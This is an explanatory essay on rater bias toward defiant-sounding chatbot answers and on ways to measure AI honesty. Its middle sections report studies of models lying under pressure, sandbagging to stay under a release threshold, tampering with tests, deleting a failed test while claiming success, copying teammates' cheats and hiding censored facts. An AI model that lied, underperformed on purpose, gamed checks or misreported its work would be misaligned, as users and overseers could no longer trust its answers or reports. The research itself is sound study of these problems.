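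Raters' politics probably affect their judgments. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites research in which people classifying political statements used party labels as a shortcut. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that public reward models tended to score left-leaning statements higher than the right-leaning statements paired with them. That result alone doesn't show whether the models reward defiance of institutions, because people on the left and the right distrust different ones. A left-leaning rater might mark down "health officials are hiding this" and reward "oil companies are hiding this".

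A single figure for contrarian bias could be misleading if the bias depends on who is being criticised. Suppose a group of raters rewards attacks on oil companies and penalises attacks on health officials equally strongly. The group's average bias would be zero, but a reward model could still learn both preferences, and a chatbot trained with it would become more critical of oil companies and more deferential to health officials.

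### Would professional raters do better?

Developers can reply that paid raters, unlike people reading a chatbot's answers at home, can work from written guidelines, look up sources and take time over each answer. Hosking and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that raters who disliked an answer also tended to see errors in it that were not there, but they thought that precise instructions, examples and training could partly reduce the problem.

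Bharadwaj and colleagues found more encouraging results on flattery. Their raters, who had passed a test for AI work and had to justify each choice in writing, chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. The study didn't compare them with casual users, so it can't show whether the screening or the written justifications lowered that rate.

Professional raters also usually judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are more likely to share the beliefs behind them. For example, the man who resents his GP would ask why doctors keep quiet about the PSA test and then decide which answer was better. A professional rater with a copy of the trial results would have less reason to favor an answer that agrees with the man.

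Ordinary users may also fail to notice when a conversation has misled them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to work out a rule from sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of those who got further examples from an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random examples. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. People who leave a conversation more confident may well rate it highly, even if they learned nothing from it.

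But looking things up helps least when both replies give the same figures, as the two PSA replies do. A rater who checks them may then choose the one that seems more honest. Guidelines that ask for "honesty" without defining it could encourage this, much as telling models to be honest changed how they wrote. No one has compared professionals with ordinary users on such a pair, so we don't know whether professionals are swayed by a defiant opening.

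Replacing people with AI judges would not guarantee an improvement. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial models available at the time chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of cases, far more often than the human raters did. Newer models may do better, and we can't infer from this result how any of them judge defiance.

Even ideal raters might not remove all deference to users, because some of it may not come from a wish for approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer regardless of who had made the claim, and did so about as often when told that the user would never see their reply. When the user and a source described as reliable backed different wrong answers, models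 that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

This suggests that a chatbot may follow "doctors are hiding this" partly because it treats the user's statement as information, and that it might give more weight to a committee's advice if the conversation included that advice. Training a chatbot to resist users could also make it worse at accepting corrections. When users made a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

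## How can honesty be measured without relying on how candid an answer sounds?

A rater who sees only a finished answer must judge its honesty mostly by how it reads. Researchers address this by collecting separate evidence of what a model believes or what it did, then comparing that with what the model says. An auditor similarly checks a company's accounts against its bank statements, however frank the finance director seems. The hard part with a language model is finding evidence that can play the same role as bank statements.

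### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues measure honesty using the model's own neutral answers. Their MASK benchmark contains 1,500 examples, and they keep 500 private in case models do better on the published ones just from having seen them. Each example concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%.

The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to see whether the model's related answers fit the same belief. They also give the model a task that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement that the true figure would undermine. A second language model reads the replies and records which value, if any, the first model asserts in each, and a program compares the values. The table shows how this works for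 the poverty rate, with 4% as an invented wrong figure.

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest | Accurate |
| 11.4% | 4% | Lie | Accurate |
| 4% | 4% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 4% | 11.4% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| 11.4% | Gives no figure | Evasive, not a lie | Accurate |
| Different each time | 4% | No belief, so not a lie | No belief |

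A model that believes the rate is 4% but writes 11.4% is lying, even though the figure it gives is true.

Most of the models Ren and colleagues tested lied often. Among ten prominent ones, the rate ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released far more capable ones, so the ranking is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. Researchers have kept using the method, for example in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. One is a request to stand by a falsehood the model has already told, and another is a request to continue a draft that contains one.

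The main honesty score is the share of examples in which a model does not lie, so evasive answers also raise it. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 73%, but no model openly told the truth in more than 46% of cases, so Claude neither lied nor told the truth in at least 27%. The second language model also makes mistakes. Researchers who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

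Critics could object that a model writing a press statement on request is doing a job, like an actor reading a script, and isn't lying. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which the text could plausibly deceive someone, but they did not check separately whether the model intended to deceive. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of role, whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. The comparison included honest answers, so a model that always confessed would have been wrong on those. This suggests that GPT-4o could usually tell that its statement was false and wasn't just confused, but the objection about playing a role still has some force.

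Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Such an instruction can therefore change what a model says as well as how it says it, although both models still lied in many cases.

MASK could test a model's honesty about whether a British GP will discuss the PSA test with a man who asks, but not about whether PSA screening is worth having, because the benchmark excludes questions on which people reasonably disagree. If a model answers yes when asked neutrally, then writes an advertisement for a private clinic claiming that GPs refuse to discuss the test, the benchmark would count that as a lie. But if the advertisement says only "doctors will not tell you this", the second model, which judges the answers, might record no clear claim, and the misleading hint would go uncounted.

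Researchers could adapt the method to measure how strongly a defiant tone indicates honesty. They would compare how often a model's defiant and conventional answers contradict its neutral ones. If both kinds did so 10% of the time, defiance would be no evidence of honesty in that model, and any extra credit raters gave it would be contrarian bias. If the rate were only 5% for defiant answers and still 10% for conventional ones, some of the extra credit would be justified.

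The method's weakest point is its assumption that a neutral answer reveals a belief. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. For practical purposes, Ren and colleagues count a consistent neutral answer as one. They found that larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which fits the idea that the models have something stable to report. By this definition, smaller models have fewer beliefs to contradict, so a fair comparison of lying should exclude examples in which a model has no belief, as the researchers did in some of their analyses.

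Consistent answers do not prove that a model believes them, though. If a developer trains a model to give the same false answer whenever anyone raises a subject, it will give that answer to the neutral questions too. The benchmark would record the model as mistaken but honest.

### Models that know more than they say

Developers of some Chinese models have trained them to avoid or misstate facts about politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines how these models answer questions about 12 of these subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refused, changed the subject or made false claims.

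The researchers could show this because they had a list of facts to check against. They started with 960 questions and kept the 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 90 for the final test. To find out what a full answer should contain, they had an American model answer each question 20 times. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three answers and a model from another company confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. They then recorded which facts each Chinese model's answers mentioned, left out or contradicted.

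A model might do poorly on such a test because it never learned the facts, but these models sometimes correctly answered questions they usually got wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose answers originally included 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty that didn't cover the sensitive subjects, its answers included 73%. It can't have learned the facts from that training, so it must have learned them earlier.

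DeepSeek-R1-0528 and two other much larger Chinese models behaved similarly, scoring below 30% on what Casademunt and colleagues call honesty. This measure reflects how accurate and complete an answer is, so a model that hadn't learned the facts would also score low. A low score indicates dishonesty only if there is also evidence that the model has learned the facts.

A user who suspects one of these chatbots of hiding something is therefore right, but asking the chatbot to admit it is an unreliable way to find out. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether its last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so a confession was slight evidence that the answer was true. Qwen3-32B's confessions were more informative, but it also tended to confess after truthful answers.

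Both models did much better when the researchers showed them their own answers as if another model had written them, picking out the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of falsehood in the models' internal activity. Although the training examples had nothing to do with China, the probes could tell many false answers from true ones, which suggests that the models represent the difference internally. A probe still needs labelled examples, and it may respond to something that merely accompanies falsehood.

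The researchers deliberately chose questions that produced false answers, so these results don't show how often the models mislead people in general. The list of facts also depends on American models, so it could include errors those models share. The method works only where somebody already knows the truth. It can establish that a model is suppressing well-documented facts about Tiananmen, but not that the model has a secret opinion about an unsettled question or knows something only its developer could confirm.

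### Rewarding a model for reporting its own faults

People who ask a chatbot to confess usually don't know what its training rewarded. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own conduct, using a reward designed for that purpose. After answering a user, the model is asked for this report, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

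A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. The report doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why rewarding a model for a report that a judge accepts should favour honesty. Suppose a proper attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of passing without solving the task. A model trained only on the test results will learn the trick. If it then denies using the trick, it may have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But a truthful admission is easy to support, because the model can point to the trick. If the judge accepts truthful admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than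 denying it.

Training would teach a model to deny cheating if admitting it meant losing the reward for passing the tests. Suppose that passing the tests and satisfying the judge are worth one point each, and that the judge accepts 90% of truthful admissions and 50% of false denials. With separate rewards, a model that passed by cheating would average 1.9 points if it admitted this and 1.5 if it denied it. If admitting it also meant losing the point for passing, the model would average only 0.9 points for the truth and still 1.5 for the denial.

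The same apology can therefore be good or bad evidence, depending on how the model learned to give it. All the rates in the table are invented, including the 20% of tasks in which the model cheats.

| What training rewards | Admits after cheating | Admits after behaving well | Chance it cheated if it admits it | Chance it cheated if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports, with no penalty for admitting | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
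| Satisfying users who want a confession | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Good answers, with a penalty for admitting faults | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

An admission meant to satisfy users barely changes the odds, as with the confessions that users coax out of chatbots. A model penalized for admissions rarely makes them, so we learn almost nothing when it doesn't make one. Both an admission and its absence are informative only in the top row, though the wording could be identical in all three rows.

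OpenAI tested its model on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and breaking instructions. On average, the model broke the rules and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. Working out what share of violations went unreported also requires knowing how often the model broke the rules. If it did so in half of all cases, it failed to report about one violation in 11, but if it did so in only a tenth, it failed to report almost half of them.

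The most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true length, and the judge often accepted these labels. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers. The same judge scored the model's reports, but these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Barak and colleagues would expect this, since even a judge that counts poorly can confirm a miscount once the model has pointed it out.

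A report that nothing went wrong is much harder to confirm than one that admits a fault, because the judge has to search the whole answer for faults, just as it would without the report. A more capable model may also get better at predicting which denials the judge will accept, which would reduce the advantage of telling the truth. OpenAI's experiments used relatively little computing power, so they do not establish whether the method will still work in larger training runs.

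Even a truthful report can leave out what matters most. Barak and colleagues examined a test in which a score above 50% would stop the developer from releasing the model, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. After a newer round of training, the model's reports on this test seemed to get worse. In most of the cases the researchers counted as failures, the report disclosed that the model had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. A model also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, and its report may omit a problem that the report form doesn't cover.

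Models admit misbehaviour less reliably when asked ordinary questions than they did in the reports OpenAI trained its models to write. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how newer models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Every model the institute examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When asked, the models did not consistently admit this, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The institute knew they had cheated because it had a full record of their actions.

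### Measuring what agents do

AI agents carry out tasks by running programs and editing files, which leaves records that researchers can check without asking the agent anything. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

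Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the rest of the range, from 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

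The largest gaps between models are too wide to be chance, but smaller ones could be. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also stops outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

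Cheating differs from dishonesty because an agent can take a forbidden shortcut and say so openly, or follow every rule and still exaggerate its results. To measure honesty, researchers have to compare the record of what an agent did with its own account. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, made this comparison for 8,600 real programming sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format. It noted the removal in its private reasoning, then told the user "Perfect!" and put a tick next to the words "Integration Tests Converted".

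Zhang used a language model to look for misleading claims of success in sessions where people used AI agents for real work, and counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. Because the work was real, the agents were unlikely to be behaving well just because they recognised a test. We can't tell from these sessions which model is most honest, because different models did different tasks for different users.

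Any such count depends on what the checking tool detects. The AI Security Institute treats its rates as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some attempts. The US standards agency NIST also warns that its counts of cheating show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about how any model behaves. A model that hid its cheating well would look better on these tests than one that cheated equally often but hid it poorly.

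Rates can also change greatly with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of programming tasks. That figure doesn't show how often the model would cheat on other tasks.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

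The cheating carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of what their teammates had done. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate when an agent is tested alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

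## How can rating procedures correct for the bias?

Checks against logs and neutral answers can't replace raters on questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether PSA screening is worthwhile. A better rating procedure could stop those raters from rewarding an answer just because it sounds defiant. Nobody appears to have tested such a procedure as a whole, but researchers have tested similar versions of most of its steps.

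| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Score accuracy, disclosure and tone separately | Tested on deliberately flawed answers, with mixed results |
| Keep the answer the same and reverse the official advice | A proposal, though developers test models with politically opposed requests |
| Add a defiant phrase to one of two answers | A proposal for chatbots, though psychologists have tested a similar design on headlines |
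| Subtract the phrase's effect from the ratings | A proposal for defiance, but public rankings do it for length, formatting and tone |
| Have raters with different politics judge the same answers | A proposal for measuring this bias |
| Train raters and refresh the training | Tested on other biases, with mixed results |

### Separate scores, with the sources at hand

A rater who makes one overall choice between two answers can mistake tone for accuracy without anyone noticing. In this procedure, raters therefore score each answer separately for accuracy (whether its claims match the evidence), disclosure (whether it includes the relevant facts, welcome or not), and tone (how it sounds). They don't score honesty, because they can't see what the model believes.

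The official and defiant PSA replies give the same figures, so they should get the same score for disclosure. The defiant one should score slightly lower for accuracy because its opening is misleading. If raters score it higher on either measure, the developer can see that its tone has affected their judgment of its content.

Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities may not be enough on its own, because it does little to help raters who can't tell that a figure is wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Separate scoring improved the language models' evaluations but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'.

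Raters should therefore have the sources in front of them. For the PSA question, these would include the European trial, the review that pooled three trials, the screening committee's minutes and the current guidance for GPs. Without the trials, raters could only check whether an answer agreed with the committee. In a stricter version, one rater would check a plain list of the answer's claims without seeing its defiant opening, and another would read the full text and score its tone.

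### The same answer under opposite official advice

Researchers also need to know whether raters reward an answer for contradicting experts. To find out, they could invent a screening test, a trial of it and an official committee. All raters would read the same trial results and the same answer, which would recommend the test without mentioning the committee. Half would learn that the committee also recommends the test, and half that it advises against it. In other questions, the answer would advise against a test, in case raters simply like screening.

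If raters gave the answer a higher disclosure score when the committee disagreed with it, that would be contrarian bias, because the answer disclosed the same facts either way. For accuracy scores, a rater could reasonably trust the answer less when experts reject it, because the experts may know something that isn't in the trial results. But raters know nothing about an invented committee's record, so they would have no good reason to trust the answer more when the committee rejects it.

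AI developers already use a similar design to test models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one subject from opposing political sides, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the model helped equally with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

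Scores for equal help ranged from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. But Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 (35%). A test that only counted phrases such as "however" would have made the two models look alike, which is another reason to score different qualities separately.

Sonnet 4.5 was partly grading its own answers, so Anthropic repeated some of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But graders can agree because they share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of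 model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A developer who replaced human raters with models would therefore need to test the models for contrarian bias too.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

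A test for contrarian bias should include questions like "Why are doctors hiding this from men?" as well as calmly worded ones. It should also compare scores within matched pairs, because a grader may score every answer too high or too low. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias.

Both companies vary the request and measure the model. The test proposed here varies the official advice and measures the rater.

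### Adding and removing the defiant phrase

The next step is to measure how much credit raters give to a phrase such as "they don't want you to know". Researchers could write two different answers, A and B, that present the same facts, and make two versions of each, identical except for the phrase. Each rater would see both A and B, with the phrase in only one of them, chosen at random. If raters saw the same answer with and without the phrase, they would guess the purpose and might choose what they thought they should.

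Let q be A's lead in quality over B, and γ the extra credit for the phrase. If p is the share of raters who choose A, the log-odds of choosing A are ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns raters' choices into scores, these log-odds equal

q + γ when A has the phrase, and
q − γ when B has it.

Suppose that raters choose A 67% of the time when A has the phrase and 47.5% of the time when B has it. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.71 and −0.10. Half their difference gives a γ of about 0.40, and half their sum gives a q of about 0.30. So A is the better answer, but the phrase affects raters' choices more than the difference in quality does.

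*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues. In the first, a similar test, 503 people in China rated headlines about the pandemic, some of which began with a word such as "Shocking!". People believed those headlines less than the plain versions. After 54 days, they rated all the headlines again without the sensational openings, and their belief in the ones that originally had them had risen.

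"Shocking!" doesn't imply that anyone is hiding something, so we can't assume that "they don't want you to know" would have the same effect, but γ could be negative. The delayed rise also means that a rating given right after reading may not predict what a user will believe two months later.

### How many comparisons the test needs

If two answers are equally good and the phrase has no effect, raters should choose the answer with the phrase 50% of the time. Suppose that they actually choose it 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

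n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. To detect a five-point difference between two groups of raters, researchers would need about 1,560 comparisons from each group.

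Comparisons by the same person are not independent, because someone who likes a defiant opening once will probably like it again. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons each rater makes and ρ is the correlation between one rater's choices. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and ρ is 0.05, the study would need about 1,520 comparisons from 76 raters. If ρ is 0.1, it would need about 2,260 from 113 raters.

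This matters less for a public ranking with many casual users than for a developer with a few full-time raters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices, in which about 60% of participants had made three or fewer comparisons.

Choices about the same question also tend to be similar, so the test needs many questions as well as many raters. A thousand comparisons about PSA testing would measure the bias on that topic precisely but reveal little about the bias on vaccines or tax.

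### Subtracting the phrase from the ratings

Once researchers have estimated γ, the developer can use it to correct ordinary ratings. The Bradley–Terry regression becomes

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + γ × (c(A) − c(B))

where r is an answer's score and c is 1 if the answer has the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The developer fixes γ at the value from the experiment, finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, and trains the chatbot on those scores alone. If an answer with the phrase beats a plain one 55% of the time, its log-odds are 0.20. Subtracting a γ of 0.40 leaves −0.20, or a win rate of 45%. Without the phrase, raters would have preferred the plain answer.

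Public rankings already adjust for style in this way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the regression that ranks models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 words against 40 counted for much more than 500 against 520. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and the next largest was 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

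Arena, as the ranking is now called, later added emoji and tone to the features it corrects for. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers, which included angry and sarcastic ones, also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's team suspects this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A harsh reply to that request is a good one, so subtracting credit for harshness would be unfair. A correction for defiance should likewise leave out cases where the user asked for a defiant answer.

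Adjusting for style can make an automatic ranking match people's preferences more closely. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which answer a model judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this adjustment raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. People's preferences can be biased too, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the adjusted ranking measures accuracy better.

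These rankings estimate the effect of style from ordinary votes, in which longer answers may also be better reasoned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says it hopes to run randomised trials. Adding the defiant phrase to answers at random would be such a trial. Good and bad answers would be equally likely to contain the phrase, so its effect on votes could be separated from the effect of answer quality.

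The developer should also give the finished reward model both versions of each answer and check that it scores them equally. This would take little effort because no person has to read the answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) similarly tests reward models by having them choose between a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one. Reward models that chose correctly more often tended to be associated with chatbots that relied less on length.

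### Raters who distrust different institutions

A single γ would be misleading if raters disagree about whom they want to see defied. In the earlier example, the bias was 0.4 for 70% of raters and −0.4 for the rest, so the average was 0.16. Subtracting 0.16 from everyone's ratings would leave a bias of 0.24 in the larger group and −0.56 in the smaller one. The developer should instead subtract each group's own γ from that group's ratings.

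The developer should recruit raters with different politics and ask them how much they trust health agencies, courts and large companies. Party alone is a crude guide, because two people who vote the same way may disagree about vaccines. All the groups should judge the same items, so that a difference between items isn't mistaken for a difference between groups. The items should also criticise different targets, such as an oil company and a health agency.

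An ordinary pool of users may not be varied enough. Among Scale AI's users, 88.6% had a college degree and the median age was 31. Such a group might trust universities or health agencies more or less than the public does, and the developer would have to ask them to find out.

Agreement between groups with opposing politics is better evidence than agreement within one group. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers. But both sides can still share an error. If everyone likes bluntness, a politically balanced group will reward it too.

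### Can training make raters less biased?

Nobody appears to have trained raters to resist contrarian bias, but psychologists have trained people to resist related errors. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both explained several biases, including the tendency, described earlier, to overlook the situation a person is in. The game also gave players practice and personal feedback.

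In two experiments, overall bias scores fell by 46% and 32% right after the game, and by 19% and 26% after the video. Two or three months later, scores were still 35% and 24% lower for the game and about 20% lower for the video. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so people may have improved partly because they had already taken a similar test.

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) later tested whether the game helped people who didn't know that anyone was measuring their bias. In a case exercise, 290 business students decided whether to enter a motor race. Careful reading of the data showed that the engine would almost certainly fail. Among students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. Scheduling, not random assignment, determined who played first,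 but the gap was at least as large among students who had played within a few days of the case. The training seems to have helped, although most trained students still made the wrong choice.

The wider evidence is weaker. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that checked whether the effects of such training lasted at least two weeks, and only one of them tested whether the effects carried over to a realistic task. It concluded that there was not enough evidence that the training substantially improves real-life decisions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found a small average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations, but every trial had an unclear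 or high risk of methodological bias.

Longer training may help more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied students who spent a semester practising five rules of reasoning, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. These students improved much more than students in other philosophy classes on four of the five rules. The benefit was still large 16 months later, but only 94 of the 397 students took the follow-up test. Students had also chosen their own classes.

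A developer could warn raters about defiant phrasing, but they might soon forget the warning. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed 541 Americans a mix of true and invented headlines and warned them about the invented ones. A warning shown before a headline that suited the reader's politics lowered belief by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who had not yet seen a warning. Two weeks later, people again moderately believed the invented headlines, and believed them more when they suited their politics. These warnings were about particular headlines, so a warning about a general habit might wear off faster or more slowly.

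Regular reminders could make the effects of rater training last longer. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory-based reminders prolong the benefit of earlier training. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game about misinformation had worn off after two months, but lasted three months in people who were tested repeatedly. A developer could mix a few matched pairs into raters' work each week and tell the raters how they did. This would refresh the training and show whether the bias was coming back.

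### When the consensus is wrong

The main objection to correcting for contrarian bias is that it could penalize people, or chatbots, for being right when the experts are wrong. In 1990, for example, many doctors still blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had already linked ulcers to a bacterium, and a 1988 trial had found that ulcers came back much less often once treatment had cleared the bacterium.

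Suppose raters in 1990 had the results of this trial and compared a chatbot's answers about the cause of ulcers. If they gave an answer 0.5 points for its better-supported conclusion and 0.4 for the phrase "they don't want you to know", the correction should remove only the 0.4 points, which come from the raters' bias.

A careless developer might instead label every answer that contradicts the consensus as contrarian, then estimate the effect of that label from ordinary ratings. If answers that blamed bacteria usually included the defiant phrase, and answers that blamed acid usually didn't, the label would appear to add 0.9 points. The table shows the result of subtracting 0.9 points from the rating of every answer that blames bacteria.

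| Answer | Raters' score | After subtracting credit for the phrase | After subtracting credit for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames bacteria, with the phrase | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blames bacteria, plainly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Blames acid, with the phrase | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Blames acid, plainly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting credit for the defiant phrase ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones, but subtracting credit for disagreeing ranks a wrong answer with that phrase first and the plain, correct answer last. Training would magnify this mistake. Suppose a chatbot gave the two plain answers equally often before training, and β, which sets how far training can move the model, is 0.1, as in earlier examples. After training, the chatbot would correctly blame bacteria 99% of the time if raters' credit for the phrase was subtracted, and 2% of the time if their credit for disagreeing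 was subtracted instead.

A writer can delete "they don't want you to know" without changing what the answer tells a patient about ulcers, but deleting the conclusion would change it. The adjustment should therefore apply only to the phrase, even if the test with the invented committee shows that raters also reward disagreement itself. The developer could in principle subtract that credit too, because the test keeps the evidence the same, but an estimate from invented committees might be too high for real questions, and any excess would penalize correct dissent. It would be safer to have a second rater check more thoroughly whether answers that contradict the consensus are accurate.

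A hint of concealment can contain real information. Until 2026, for example, a chatbot could have cited the guidance that told GPs not to bring up the PSA test. That would have been specific, true and easy to check, so it would have deserved credit for disclosure. Only an unsupported hint of concealment should count as a defiant phrase, and labelers have to look for evidence before deciding there is none.

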